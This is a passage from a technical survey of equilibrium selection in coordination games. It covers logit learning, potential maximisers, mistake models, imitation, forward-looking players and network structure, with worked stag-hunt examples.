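| B, A | 0 | 0 |
| B, B | 2 | 2 |

The product of the players' losses from deviating is 10 at (A,A) and 4 at (B,B), so (A,A) is risk-dominant and maximises the weighted potential. (A,A) is also the robust equilibrium and the one that survives in a global game, but logit learning selects (B,B).

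When β is large, a mistake that lowers a player's payoff by c has a probability of about exp(−βc). The players can leave (A,A) if player 2 chooses B, which loses only 1, because player 1's best response is then B. They can leave (B,B) only if one of them makes a mistake that loses 2. Player 1 would lose 10 by deviating from (A,A), but this does not make (A,A) harder to leave, because player 2's smaller mistake is enough.

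Solving for the long-run probabilities gives:

| Precision | (A,A) | (B,B) |
|---|---|---|
| β = 0.5 | 0.44 | 0.32 |
| β = 1 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| β = 3 | 0.09 | 0.90 |

At low precision (A,A) is still the more common outcome, so the limit can be a poor guide to players who make many mistakes.

Changing the units of one player's payoffs can reverse the selection. If player 2's payoffs are ten times as large, the losses are 10 and 10 at (A,A), and 2 and 20 at (B,B). This doesn't change either player's best response to any belief, or which equilibrium is risk-dominant. But the smallest loss from a mistake is now 10 at (A,A) and 2 at (B,B), so logit learning selects (A,A).

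The logit rule uses the same β for everyone, which makes players with more at stake more careful. If player i's precision were β/wᵢ instead, where wᵢ is that player's weight in the potential, the weights would cancel and the long-run probabilities would again be proportional to exp(βP). In the game above, the precisions would be β/12 for player 1 and β/3 for player 2. *Log-linear dynamics and local potential* (Okada and Tercieux, 2012) also gives a modified process for two-by-two games, the relative log-linear dynamic, that selects the maximiser when the players have different weights. A modeller who uses such a rule needs a reason to think that people judge mistakes relative to their own stakes.

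### Adding up the cost of mistakes

In *The logit-response dynamics*, Alós-Ferrer and Netzer (2010) turned the comparison of mistakes into a test that applies to any finite game and any rule about who revises when. They measure each move by its waste, the sum of the payoffs that the revising players each give up by not choosing best responses to the current profile.

A tree for a profile has one arrow from every other profile to a profile that the players could move to next, arranged so that following the arrows always leads to the chosen profile. The tree's total waste is the sum of the waste on its arrows. A profile is stochastically stable exactly when no other profile has a tree with less total waste than its own best tree. In the game with unequal stakes, the lowest total waste is 1 for (B,B) and 2 for (A,A).

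In the stag hunt, the totals are 1 for Hare-Hare and 3 for Stag-Stag, and they differ by the same amount as the two outcomes' potentials. This holds in every exact potential game if players revise one at a time. Suppose player i can get at most M against the others' current actions. Moving from a to a′ wastes M − uᵢ(a′), and moving back wastes M − uᵢ(a). The move from a to a′ therefore wastes uᵢ(a) − uᵢ(a′) more than the move back, which equals P(a) − P(a′) because the potential is exact.

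Each profile b has a tree with the lowest total. Reversing the arrows on that tree's path from a to b turns it into a tree for a and changes the total by P(b) − P(a). If a has the higher potential, the total falls, so the tree with the lowest total overall must lead to a potential maximiser.

The argument requires an exact potential, because otherwise the differences in waste along the path do not add up to the difference in potential. In *On the convergence of logit-response to (strict) Nash equilibria* (2016), Alós-Ferrer and Netzer call the selection of potential maximisers a "knife-edge result". The result fails for weighted potentials. It can fail more severely for generalised ordinal potentials, which only have to rise whenever a player gains by changing strategy, since logit learning may then favour profiles that are not equilibria.

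### When players revise together

The argument also requires that players revise one at a time. Suppose three players each choose 0 or 1 and all receive the same payoff, so this common payoff is an exact potential.

| Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 | Everyone gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Any other combination | | | 0 |

All 0 and all 1 are strict equilibria, and all 0 maximises the potential. If players revise one at a time, moving from all 0 to all 1 has a minimum waste of 4, where waste is the total payoff players lose by making switches that are not best responses. For example, player 1 can switch and lose 1, then player 2 can switch and lose 3, after which player 3 gains by switching. The minimum waste in the other direction is only 3, because once one player has left all 1, the other two can follow with best responses.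 Logit learning therefore selects all 0.

Now suppose that any group of players sometimes revises together. If players 1 and 2 switch to 1 at the same time, each responds to a profile in which the other still chooses 0, so the waste is only 1 for each, or 2 in total. Player 3's best response is then to choose 1. Leaving all 1 still involves a waste of at least 3, so the process selects all 1, although every player's payoff and the potential are higher at all 0.

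Switching together wastes less in this game because the second player to switch would lose more than the first. In a supermodular game with two actions, another player's switch to action 1 never makes action 1 less attractive, so switching to it together wastes at least as much as switching in turn. In *Robust stochastic stability* (2015), Alós-Ferrer and Netzer proved that logit learning selects potential maximisers under any revision scheme in symmetric supermodular games with two actions. The stag hunt is one of these games.

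In a wider class of games, the players reach an equilibrium, though not necessarily the maximiser. Alós-Ferrer and Netzer assume that each player sometimes revises alone and that the game is weakly acyclic, meaning that from every profile some sequence of best responses by one player at a time leads to a strict equilibrium. Every stochastically stable state is then a strict equilibrium.

The proof starts with a tree for a profile that is not a strict equilibrium. It adds arrows along a sequence of best responses from that profile to a strict equilibrium and removes the arrows they replace. The added arrows have zero waste, but one of the removed arrows led out of the strict equilibrium and must have had positive waste. The new tree therefore has less total waste, so the original profile cannot be stochastically stable.

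Exact potential games are weakly acyclic if all their pure equilibria are strict, but the result can fail when there are ties. Suppose two players each get 0 if both choose B and 1 otherwise. At (A,A), neither player loses by switching to B alone, so if they sometimes revise together, they can reach (B,B) without waste. All four profiles are then stochastically stable, although (B,B) is not an equilibrium and has the lowest potential. One theorem in Alós-Ferrer and Netzer's 2010 paper did not account for such ties, and their later paper corrects it.

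### When everyone revises at once

Auletta, Ferraioli and colleagues, in *Logit Dynamics with Concurrent Updates for Local Interaction Games*, studied the extreme case in which all players revise in every period. They showed that this process satisfies detailed balance exactly when the game's potential is a sum of potentials for pairs of players. In such a game with n players, the long-run probability of profile a is proportional to

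exp(−(n − 2)βP(a)) × Σ_b exp(β Σᵢ P(bᵢ, a₋ᵢ)),

where b runs over all profiles. Each term inside the second exponential is the potential when only player i has moved to their action in b. Unlike exp(βP(a)), this probability depends on the potential at neighbouring profiles as well as at a.

For the stag hunt at β = 1, the two processes compare as follows:

| Outcome | One hunter revises at a time | Both always revise |
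|---|---|---|
| Hare-Hare | 0.81 | 0.72 |
| Stag-Stag | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| One of each | 0.08 | 0.25 |

When both hunters revise every period, hunter 1 responds to what hunter 2 did in the previous period, which was itself a response to what hunter 1 did in the period before that. Their current actions therefore belong to two separate chains of responses and are independent in the long run. Each hunter chooses Hare 85 per cent of the time under either process, but they coordinate less often when they revise together.

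Auletta and colleagues found that such averages agree whenever the players form two groups and each player interacts only with members of the other group. For other networks they bound the difference between the averages. But behaviour can differ greatly even when the averages are equal. Suppose two players each get 1 if their actions differ and 0 if they match. If they revise one at a time with β = 3, their actions differ 95 per cent of the time, but if both revise at every step, their actions differ only half the time, however high β is. When β is high, two players who both chose A are likely to both switch to B and then both switch back.

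Selection can survive joint revisions if they become rare enough as mistakes become rare. In the three-player game, suppose the probability that any given group of two or more players revises together is about exp(−2β). This adds 2 to the waste of every joint move, so players 1 and 2 can no longer leave all 0 together with a total waste below 4. Leaving all 1 still requires a waste of 3, so the process selects all 0 again.

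In *Revisiting log-linear learning* (2012), Marden and Shamma developed variants of the logit rule that keep potential maximisers as the only stochastically stable states when players revise simultaneously, have different actions available at different times, or have limited information about payoffs. They wanted to use these variants to control systems of many interacting machines. Engineers can program machines to follow such a rule, but economists who use it to predict human behaviour need evidence that people follow it.

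### Games with only a local potential

Logit learning can also select an equilibrium in some games that have no exact or weighted potential. Okada and Tercieux studied local potentials, which bound the gains from steps between neighbouring actions. They proved that a local potential maximiser is stochastically stable if either the local potential or the payoffs are supermodular. An earlier version of their paper, *Log-linear Dynamics and Local Potential* (2008), states that the weights on steps must be constant, so a local potential cannot give one step twice the weight of another.

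The three-action game from Morris and Ui shows what this condition involves. Their local potential for it has a different weight for each of the two steps, but the following function, which has a constant weight of 1, also works:

| Own action | Against 0 | Against 1 | Against 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 5 | 0 |
| 1 | 5 | 9 | 8 |
| 2 | 0 | 8 | 10 |

The function must change by at least the player's gain for each step down from action 2, and in five of the six cases it changes by exactly that much. In the sixth, a player facing action 0 gains 3 by moving from 2 to 1, and the function rises by 5. The game is supermodular and the function is highest at (2, 2), so logit learning selects that profile.

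The tree test gives the same answer. The smallest waste from a mistake that takes the players from (0, 0) to (1, 1) is 2, and the smallest from (1, 1) to (2, 2) is 1, so the tree for (2, 2) has a total waste of 3. The totals are 4 for (1, 1) and 6 for (0, 0).

As in Morris and Ui's proof, supermodularity matters because the local potential bounds incentives in only one direction. Without supermodularity, an initial difference in behaviour can reverse. Okada and Tercieux give a game without it in which the local potential maximiser is not guaranteed to be stochastically stable.

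*Robust Stochastic Stability in Dynamic and Reactive Environments* (Collins, Hines and colleagues, 2021) applies a similar comparison to two-action games whose payoffs change with the history of play. It compares the changing game with a fixed exact potential game whose potential is highest only when every player chooses action 1. The payoff from action 1 must be at least as high in the changing game as in the fixed one, and the payoff from action 0 at most as high, even if more of the other players choose 1 in the changing game.

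The proof compares logit learning in the two games. The same player revises in both at each date, and the random draws are linked so that anyone who chooses 1 in the fixed game also chooses 1 in the changing game. The outcome in which everyone chooses 1 is therefore at least as likely in the changing game as in the fixed game at every date, so it must be stochastically stable in the changing game too.

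Their application is to an epidemic in which people decide whether to take precautions. A cautious person gets q + I for each cautious neighbour, where I is the share of people infected and q measures willingness to take precautions when there is no disease. A careless person gets 1 for each careless neighbour. Precautions reduce infections, which weakens the reason for taking precautions. But if q + I eventually stays above some fixed number greater than 1, universal caution is the only potential maximiser of the game with that number in place of q + I. Universal caution is then stochastically stable in the epidemic as well.

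## How selection changes with other mistakes and other learning rules

Under the logit rule, players make a mistake less often the more payoff it loses them, which is why the potential determines the long-run frequencies. In the best-known evolutionary models of the early 1990s, by Kandori, Mailath and Rob (1993) and Young (1993), players usually choose a best response but make mistakes with a small fixed probability, regardless of how much payoff they lose.

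### Counting mistakes

Suppose 100 hunters each play the stag hunt against all the others and revise their choices one at a time. A hunter prefers Stag only if at least 75 of the other 99 hunt stag. When everyone hunts hare, it takes 75 mistaken switches to make Stag a best response for the rest, but when everyone hunts stag, it takes only 25 to make Hare a best response. If each mistake has probability ε, the population leaves all-Hare with probability roughly ε⁷⁵ and all-Stag with probability roughly ε²⁵. As ε shrinks, the population spends almost all its time at all-Hare.

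Mailath and colleagues proved that large populations select the risk-dominant equilibrium in symmetric two-action games with two strict symmetric equilibria. Uniform mistakes therefore select the potential maximiser in these games, even though the chance of a mistake doesn't depend on how much payoff it loses. This happens because the payoff advantage of one action over the other changes linearly with the share of players who choose it. A hunter loses 3 by leaving all-Hare and 1 by leaving all-Stag, so overturning all-Hare takes three times as many mistakes as overturning all-Stag.

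When one action's payoff advantage over the other is not linear in the share of the population using it, the potential maximiser can differ from the equilibrium that takes the most mistakes to overturn, even with two actions. Sandholm, in *Stochastic Evolutionary Game Dynamics*, gives an example in which Hare has a payoff of 2 and Stag has a payoff of 7x², where x is the share of the population hunting stag. This is the expected payoff if hunters meet in threes and a stag hunter gets 7 when both partners also hunt stag and nothing otherwise. If the players in the three-player game switch from Hare to Stag one after another, their gains are −2, −2 and 5. These add up to 1, so all-Stag maximises the potential. But Stag is a best response only if x is above 0.53, so all-Hare takes more mistakes to overturn.

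Sandholm calculated the long-run frequencies for 100 players. When players choose at random 10 per cent of the time, at least 88 of them hunt hare in nearly every period. Under the logit rule with a precision of 4, all 100 hunt stag almost all the time.

### A third action

Young's 1993 paper contains a two-player game in which the disagreement comes from an extra action. The table gives a player's payoffs.

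| Own action | Against 0 | Against 1 | Against 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 5 | 7 | 5 |
| 2 | 0 | 5 | 8 |

The profiles (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2) are all strict equilibria. Uniform mistakes select (1, 1), but in *Monotone methods for equilibrium selection under perfect foresight dynamics*, Oyama, Takahashi and Hofbauer (2008) found a monotone potential, which bounds incentives in one direction, with its maximum at (2, 2).

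Uniform mistakes select (1, 1) because a large population needs more mistakes to leave it than to leave (0, 0) or (2, 2). If everyone chooses action 1, two-fifths of the players must switch to action 2 by mistake before action 2 becomes a best response. If everyone chooses action 2, action 1 becomes a best response once three-eighths of the players switch to action 0, since actions 1 and 2 then both yield 5 on average. If everyone chooses action 0, one-eighth of the players switching to action 1 is enough to make action 1 a best response. The population therefore spends most of its time at (1, 1).

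A player who chooses 0 when everyone else chooses 2 loses 8, while a player who chooses 1 loses only 3. With uniform mistakes, the two are equally likely. If players only chose action 1 by mistake, three-fifths of them would have to do so to move the population away from (2, 2), and the population would select that profile. Two players who follow the logit rule also end up at (2, 2), because they rarely make the mistake that loses 8.

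### Mistake rates that depend on the situation

Bergin and Lipman (1996), in *Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations*, asked what the mistakes represent. Most writers had called them experiments, but Bergin and Lipman doubted that people already earning the game's highest payoff would experiment as often as people who could still earn more. Their example has two actions, here called A and B.

| Own action | Against A | Against B |
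|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 0 |
| B | 4 | 6 |

Everyone prefers all-A to all-B. But B is a best response once two-fifths of the players choose it, so it takes mistakes by two-fifths of the population to overturn all-A and by three-fifths to overturn all-B. With uniform mistakes, a large population therefore selects all-B.

Now suppose players make mistakes at rate ε when B is the best response, and at the lower rate ε^α, with α above 1, when A is the best response. In a population of N, the probability of leaving all-A is then about ε^(0.4αN), and the probability of leaving all-B is about ε^(0.6N). If α is greater than 3/2, the population selects all-A because it is harder to leave. For the population to select all-Stag in the stag hunt, α would have to be greater than 3. If hunters made a mistake once in a hundred revisions when Hare was best, they would have to make one less than once in a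 million revisions when Stag was best.

Bergin and Lipman's theorem covers any process with finitely many states and almost any way of adding mistakes to it. Any long-run distribution that is possible without mistakes is close to one that arises with suitably chosen small mistake rates. A population that makes no mistakes can stay at any strict equilibrium forever, so for each strict equilibrium there are mistake rates that select it.

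Mistake rates change the selection only if they shrink at different speeds in different states. If players always made ten times as many mistakes in one state as in another, the selection as both rates went to zero would be the same as with equal rates. The theorem therefore does not imply that selection is sensitive to every small difference in behaviour. Bergin and Lipman did not argue for any particular rates. They concluded that such predictions need a model of why people make mistakes.

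In *Evolution in Games with Endogenous Mistake Probabilities* (van Damme and Weibull, 2002), players can reduce their mistakes by incurring a control cost, which they weigh against the payoffs they would lose through mistakes. Kolstad (2024), in *Evolution with endogenous mutations*, notes that players then make fewer mistakes at the risk-dominant equilibrium, which strengthens the case for it. Kolstad attributes this result to the players' attention to payoff losses, not to the control costs.

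In the game above, a player at all-A earns 8 and would lose 4 by switching, while a player at all-B earns 6 and would lose 6. Players make fewer mistakes at all-A if they try other actions less often when they are doing well, but fewer at all-B if they are more careful when they would lose more by making a mistake. Choosing between these descriptions requires evidence of how people behave in experiments, because theory alone is not enough.

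### Adding an action that nobody should choose

Even if mistakes are uniform, which equilibrium is selected can depend on actions that rational players would never choose. Kim and Wong (2010), in *Long-run equilibria with dominated strategies*, proved that for any strict equilibrium of a symmetric game, adding one action that is strictly worse than all the original ones can make that equilibrium the only one selected. Weidenholzer (2010), in *Long-run equilibria, dominated strategies, and local interactions*, explains their example, which adds an action C to Bergin and Lipman's game. W is a large number.

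| Own action | Against A | Against B | Against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 0 | −W |
| B | 4 | 6 | −2W |
| C | −3W | −3W | −3W |

Suppose there are 101 players, W is 1,000, and everyone chooses B until one player chooses C by mistake. Against the other 100 players, someone who was choosing B now gets an average of about −14 by staying with B and −10 by switching to A. A is therefore everyone's best response, so one mistake is enough to overturn all-B. Overturning all-A still takes about 40 mistakes, so the population selects all-A.

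The logit rule would still select all-B in this example. A player who switches from B to C loses 3,006, whereas the players can move from all-B to all-A through a series of smaller mistakes with losses totalling 183. But a dominated action with a smaller loss could change the logit selection too. If C's payoff were −1 against A and B, and −3,000 against itself, a player who chose C at all-B would lose only 7, and A would still become the best response for everyone else. Overturning all-A would require a loss of 82, so the logit rule would now select all-A. The enlarged game has no exact potential, so the theorem about logit learning and potential maximisers does not apply to it.

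Both objections are weaker when players interact only with their neighbours. Weidenholzer places the players on a circle. If each plays only with the two people next to them, one player who chooses C can lead only two others to switch to A, and the remaining B players then bring them back to B. But a single B player among A players can convert one neighbour after another. If each player interacts with k people on either side, a risk-dominant action is still selected after any dominated actions are added, provided the population is larger than (k + 1)(3k + 1), which is 8 if k is 1 and 21 if k is 2.

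Lee, Szeidl and Valentinyi, in *Contagion and State Dependent Mutations*, answer Bergin and Lipman in a similar way. They show that for any given pattern of mistake rates, a large enough population with local interaction selects the risk-dominant equilibrium. Opolot (2016), in *Contagion and Equilibrium Selection in Networks*, extends both answers to other networks through which an action can spread by best responses, as long as mistake rates do not depend on population size.

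### Copying successful players

Players who choose best responses have to work out what each action would earn them, while imitators only need to see how others are doing. In the imitative rules that Sandholm describes, a revising player observes someone chosen at random and copies that person's action with a probability that depends on payoffs, so an action that has died out can return only through a mistake.

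In 1996 Arthur Robson and Fernando Vega-Redondo showed that imitation can favour the payoff-dominant equilibrium when players meet in random pairs. Suppose 100 hunters pair off at random in each round, then all copy the action that earned more on average in that round. If everyone hunts hare and two hunters switch to Stag by mistake, they may be paired together. They then get 4 each while everyone else gets 3, so the others copy them.

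Moving back from all-Stag to all-Hare is much harder. A few hare hunters earn 3 each and spoil the hunt for any stag hunters they meet, but the other stag hunters still earn 4. Even if every hare hunter meets a stag hunter, it takes 21 mistakes to bring the average payoff from Stag below 3. Two mistakes can be enough to leave all-Hare, so the population selects all-Stag.

The potential cannot predict this outcome because it omits the part of a player's payoff that depends only on what others do. Imitators respond to this part because they compare the payoffs of people with different partners. When two stag hunters meet, most of each one's payoff of 4 comes from the other's choice, and a hare hunter who copies them may not meet another stag hunter.

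The result also depends on matching hunters in random pairs. If every hunter played against all the others in each round, Stag would earn more on average than Hare only when more than about three-quarters of the population chose it. Imitators would then select all-Hare, as players who choose best responses do.

### Attitudes to risk

Mohammadi, Gao and Zhang (2026), in *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games*, keep best responses and mistakes but change how players value an uncertain payoff. Instead of its average, they use

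(1/γ) ln E[exp(γ × payoff)],

where E stands for the average over possible partners. The risk parameter γ is positive for players who like risk and negative for players who dislike it. As γ approaches 0, the formula approaches the ordinary average.

In the stag hunt, Hare pays 3 for certain, while Stag pays 4 or nothing. Stag is a best response if the share of stag hunters in the population is at least

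(exp(3γ) − 1) / (exp(4γ) − 1).

| Risk parameter γ | Share of stag hunters needed |
|---|---|
| −1 | 97% |
| 0 | 75% |
| 0.61 | 50% |
| 1 | 36% |

With uniform mistakes, a large population selects all-Hare if γ is below 0.61 and all-Stag if it is above. A hunter with γ = 0.61 has a strong taste for risk, valuing an even chance of 4 or nothing as much as a certain 3. Under the logit rule the cutoff is about 0.90, because the size of each loss matters as well as the number of mistakes. The two rules select different equilibria when γ is between the two cutoffs.

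Mohammadi and colleagues proved that each rule has one such cutoff in every symmetric two-action coordination game where the payoff-dominant equilibrium differs from the maximin equilibrium. The maximin equilibrium, Hare-Hare in the stag hunt, is the one whose action has the better worst-case payoff. Populations more risk-seeking than the cutoff select the payoff-dominant equilibrium, and more risk-averse ones select the maximin equilibrium. If one equilibrium is both payoff-dominant and maximin, large populations select it whatever their attitude to risk.

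With uniform mistakes, the population still selects the potential maximiser if the potential is calculated from suitably transformed payoffs. When γ is positive, players who use the formula above choose the same actions as players who maximise the average of exp(γ × payoff). Replacing each payoff in the stag hunt with exp(γ × payoff) gives a new coordination game, and the population selects that game's potential maximiser. The potential of the original game gives the wrong answer only because it is calculated from payoffs that do not reflect how these hunters value risk.

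Mohammadi and colleagues also simulated a game between two populations of 100 players that prefer different equilibria. When one population became more risk-seeking, more runs ended at the equilibrium it preferred. With uniform mistakes, a sufficiently risk-seeking population also selects the payoff-dominant equilibrium in symmetric coordination games with more than two actions, if it is large enough. For two populations under the logit rule, Mohammadi and colleagues could identify the selected equilibrium only when one equilibrium is both payoff-dominant and maximin.

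### Players who look ahead

In all these models, players respond to what others are doing now or did recently. In 1995, Akihiko Matsui and Kiminori Matsuyama proposed a model in which players look ahead and never make mistakes. It suits decisions that people can change only occasionally, such as choosing a career.

Each role in the game has a large population, and players from the different populations continually meet at random. A player must keep an action until the next chance to revise, which arrives at random, after one unit of time on average. The player therefore picks the action with the highest expected payoff over that period, discounting later payoffs at a rate θ. This rate measures the friction in the model and is low when players are patient or can revise often. A perfect foresight path is a course of play in which everyone who revises makes the best choice given what will actually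 happen.

An equilibrium is absorbing if every perfect foresight path that starts close enough to it converges to it. It is globally accessible if, from every starting point, at least one perfect foresight path converges to it. If an equilibrium has both properties, no other equilibrium has either.

Suppose everyone is hunting stag, but each hunter expects all the others to switch to Hare at their first opportunity. After time t, a share e⁻ᵗ of the population still hunts stag. For the first hunter who can revise, Stag is worth an average of

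4(1 + θ)/(2 + θ)

over the commitment, and Hare is worth 3. Hare is better if θ is below 2. Later hunters have even more reason to switch, so the expectation fulfils itself.

The opposite move is impossible. If everyone is hunting hare and expects the others to switch to Stag, Stag is worth 4/(2 + θ) to the first hunter to switch, which is less than 2 however small θ is. Hare-Hare is therefore absorbing for any amount of friction, and globally accessible if θ is below 2. If θ is above 2, nobody wants to be the first to leave Stag-Stag, so both equilibria are absorbing.

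As θ goes to zero, the first hunter gives equal weight to every share of stag hunters between 0 and 1. A player at the cutoff in a global game with a large population holds the same belief. Satoru Takahashi showed in 2008 that the dynamic model can be rewritten as a game of incomplete information, in which the time when a player revises serves as that player's private information.

Hofbauer and Sorger proved in 1999 that, when the discount rate is small, the potential maximiser of a symmetric two-player potential game is the only state that is absorbing and globally accessible. They later extended the result to games with a separate population for each role. Their argument treats the whole path as a single choice. Any path that maximises the discounted total of the potential is a perfect foresight path, just as any profile that maximises the potential is an equilibrium.

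As the hunters move from all-Stag to all-Hare, the average potential falls from 1 to 0.75 when a quarter of those in each role have switched, and then rises to 3. If θ is small, the later gain outweighs the temporary fall, so the best path leads to the maximiser. Here the players' expectations are enough to move them past the low point, whereas under the logit rule they need to make mistakes.

Oyama and colleagues extended the theorem to games with a monotone potential where either the game or the potential is supermodular. In these games, the maximiser is globally accessible when friction is small. If the monotone potential is strict, the maximiser is also absorbing for any amount of friction. As in Morris and Ui's proof of robustness, the potential bounds behaviour from above and below. Here the bounds are two paths that both converge to the maximiser, and a perfect foresight path must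 exist between them.

The theorem covers Young's three-action game because the game's monotone potential is supermodular, even though the game itself is not. Forward-looking players therefore select (2, 2) rather than (1, 1), which uniform mistakes select. The population could leave (2, 2) easily only if many players chose 0 by accident, and forward-looking players have no reason to choose 0.

Oyama and colleagues showed that in supermodular games, an absorbing equilibrium stays absorbing even if players hold different and mistaken beliefs about the future path of play, as long as they could justify those beliefs by assuming that everyone else is rational.

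Dominated actions also disrupt selection less here, because the iterated method of Oyama and Tercieux applies to forward-looking players too. In Kim and Wong's example, the method's first stage removes C. B is then a best response for any player who expects the other to play it with probability at least 2/5, and the two players' thresholds add up to less than 1. All-B is therefore absorbing and globally accessible when friction is small, and is also robust to small doubts about payoffs.

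Some games have no equilibrium with both properties. In a three-player game from Morris and Ui, the players get 6, 1 and 1 if all choose A, 2 each if all choose B, and nothing otherwise. Oyama and colleagues varied player 1's payoff from all A. At its original value, all B is absorbing, and it is globally accessible when friction is small, so forward-looking players select it even though the game has no robust pure equilibrium.

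If player 1 gets strictly between 6 and 6 + 2√6 (about 10.9), both equilibria are globally accessible when friction is small, so neither is absorbing. Suppose the payoff is 7 and everyone is choosing B. The players in role 1 can start switching to A if they expect the others to follow once about 42 per cent of role 1 has switched, and at that point the others do want to follow. If everyone is choosing A, the players in roles 2 and 3 can start switching to B in the same way, and role 1 joins once about 42 per cent of them have switched. Either move can succeed if everyone expects it, so the payoffs alone do not determine where this society ends up.

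## Selection on fixed networks and how long it takes

People deciding whether to switch to a new messaging app mostly care about what a few friends and colleagues use, and those people have contacts of their own. A graph can represent this, with players as points and links between those who interact. On a fixed graph, the potential maximiser is simple, but the time players take to reach it can vary greatly between graphs.

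### Adoption on a graph

Each player chooses whether to adopt an action and makes the same choice with every neighbour. A player with dᵢ neighbours who adopts gets the number of adopting neighbours minus θdᵢ, and a player who doesn't adopt gets 0. Adopting is therefore best when the share of adopting neighbours is above θ. Apart from a change of units, this is the stag hunt played with every neighbour. θ is 3/4 if adopting means choosing Stag, and 1/4 if it means choosing Hare.

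The game has an exact potential on every graph:

P = (number of links between two adopters) − θ × (sum of the adopters' dᵢ).

When a player adopts, the first term rises by the number of adopting neighbours and the second by θdᵢ, so the potential changes by exactly the player's gain.

Wang, Akyol and Vasconcelos (2026), in *Learning to Coordinate over Networks with Bounded Rationality*, find the maximiser with the graph Laplacian. This is the matrix L = D − A, where D has the numbers dᵢ on its diagonal and A has a 1 for each pair of linked players and 0 elsewhere. Let a be the list of actions, with 1 for adopters and 0 for the rest. Then aᵀLa is the number of mixed links, which join an adopter to a non-adopter. The sum of the adopters' dᵢ counts each link between two adopters twice and each mixed link once, so

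P(a) = (1/2 − θ) Σ dᵢaᵢ − (1/2) aᵀLa.

If θ is below 1/2, the potential is highest when everyone adopts, whatever the shape of the network. The first term is highest there, and the second term, which can only lower the potential, is zero because no links are mixed. If θ is above 1/2, the same argument selects the profile in which nobody adopts. At exactly 1/2, only mixed links affect the potential, so on any connected network the two uniform profiles tie as maximisers, since every other profile has at least one mixed link.

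The structure of the network does affect which equilibria exist besides the two uniform profiles. Suppose six players form two triangles joined by a single link, and θ is 0.4. If only the first triangle adopts, its player on the joining link has two adopting neighbours out of three and keeps adopting. The player at the other end of the link has one out of three and does not adopt. This split is an equilibrium with a potential of 0.2, compared with 1.4 when everyone adopts. Zhang and Vasconcelos (2024), in *On the role of network structure in learning to coordinate*, state that the two uniform profiles are the only pure equilibria, which this example contradicts. Their result about the maximiser is still correct.

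### Payoffs averaged over neighbours

Adding up payoffs across neighbours gives well-connected players more at stake. A modeller might prefer to average them, so that an adopter gets the share of adopting neighbours minus θ. Averaging divides player i's payoffs by dᵢ, which doesn't change best responses. P is now a weighted potential, with weight 1/dᵢ for player i, and its maximiser is unchanged.

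An exact potential usually no longer exists. Take two linked players, i and j, and let i adopt, then j adopt, then i give up, then j give up. The costs and the effects of other neighbours cancel, and the gains around this loop add up to

1/dⱼ − 1/dᵢ.

The sum is zero only if the two players have the same number of neighbours. On a connected graph, an exact potential therefore requires every player to have the same number of neighbours, which is what it means for the graph to be regular.

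Because the game is supermodular, a weighted potential is enough for the results on robustness and global games. But the long-run probabilities under logit learning are no longer proportional to exp(βP), and in the earlier game with unequal stakes, logit learning selected an equilibrium that did not maximise the weighted potential. Newton (2019), in *Conventions under Heterogeneous Choice Rules*, shows that a convention is stochastically stable under logit learning if its action is risk-dominant for every player, even if some have much more at stake than others. With a common θ below 1/2, adopting meets this condition, so logit learning selects the potential maximiser here. Neither action met the condition in the game with unequal stakes, because one player had more to lose by leaving (A,A) and the other by leaving (B,B).

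### Why links matter at a fixed level of noise

As mistakes vanish, logit learning with summed payoffs selects the potential maximiser on every connected graph. At a finite precision β, the time the players spend at other profiles depends on the network. The table gives the long-run probability that all four players in a small network adopt when θ is 1/4 and β is 2.

| Network | Links | Probability that all adopt |
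|---|---|---|
| Star | 3 | 0.49 |
| Line | 3 | 0.51 |
| Triangle with a fourth player attached | 4 | 0.69 |
| Ring | 4 | 0.76 |
| All links but one | 5 | 0.86 |
| All links | 6 | 0.95 |

Wang and colleagues proved that adding a link always raises the probability of the maximiser. If θ is below 1/2, a new link raises the potential of all-adopt by 1 − 2θ. It raises the potential of another profile by that much only if both linked players adopt in it, and otherwise lowers that profile's potential or leaves it unchanged. The potential of all-adopt therefore rises relative to some other profiles and never falls relative to any.

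For a regular graph with N players who each have K neighbours, they also derived a guarantee. If m players adopt, there are at most mK/2 links between them, so the potential is at most K(1/2 − θ)m. Using this bound for every profile makes the sum of the exp(βP) terms a binomial expansion, and the probability that all adopt is at least

[1 / (1 + exp(−βK(1/2 − θ)))]ᴺ.

With 14 players and θ = 0.3, a precision of 12.2 is enough for a probability of 90 per cent when each player has two neighbours, and 4.1 is enough when each has six. The guarantee depends on β and K only through their product, so it can be maintained at a lower precision if players have more neighbours.

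Much of this advantage comes from adding up payoffs. A player with more neighbours loses more by making a mistake, and the logit rule makes mistakes rarer when they lose more. If payoffs are averaged instead, the guarantee no longer depends on K. For four players with θ = 1/4 and a precision of 4 on average payoffs, the probability that all adopt is 0.76 on the ring and 0.77 when everyone is linked. In *Rationality and connectivity in stochastic learning for networked coordination games*, Zhang and Vasconcelos (2023) averaged the benefit of adopting but let its cost rise with the number of neighbours. They found that extra links can sometimes make up for lower precision. Whether a denser network makes people more reliable therefore depends on whether they care more about a decision that involves more contacts.

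The table also suggests that spreading a given number of links evenly is better. The line does slightly better than the star, and the ring does better than the triangle with a fourth player attached. Wang and colleagues proved that, for small β, regular graphs are best, or nearly regular ones if the links cannot be divided equally. The number of links fixes how far the potential of all-adopt lies above the average over all profiles, but the spread of the other profiles' potentials depends on the sum of the squared dᵢ. A larger sum means a wider spread, which increases the total of exp(βP) over those profiles. The sum is smallest when everyone has the same number of neighbours.

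For larger β the evidence is weaker. Regular graphs maximise a lower bound on the probability, and a regular graph with 14 players and 42 links did better than all the irregular graphs that Wang and colleagues generated at random. They leave open whether regular graphs always do better. They also state a theorem for large networks at any β, which treats the potential of a randomly chosen profile as normally distributed. But in a large network the sum of exp(βP) depends mainly on rare profiles with very high potentials. The theorem needs a further argument to cover these, because a normal approximation describes typical profiles.

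Extra links can cost more than they are worth. In *Optimal Teaming for Coordination with Bounded Rationality via Convex Optimization*, Wang, Anubi and Vasconcelos (2025) let a designer choose how strongly to connect each pair of players, at a cost. If any pair can be linked, the best design connects every pair equally strongly, and that strength falls as the players become more precise.

### Uniform mistakes and the star

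With uniform mistakes, the potential no longer gives the long-run probabilities. In *Generalized risk-dominance and asymmetric dynamics*, Pęski (2010) proved that the risk-dominant convention is still stochastically stable on every network, which had been unclear for many years.
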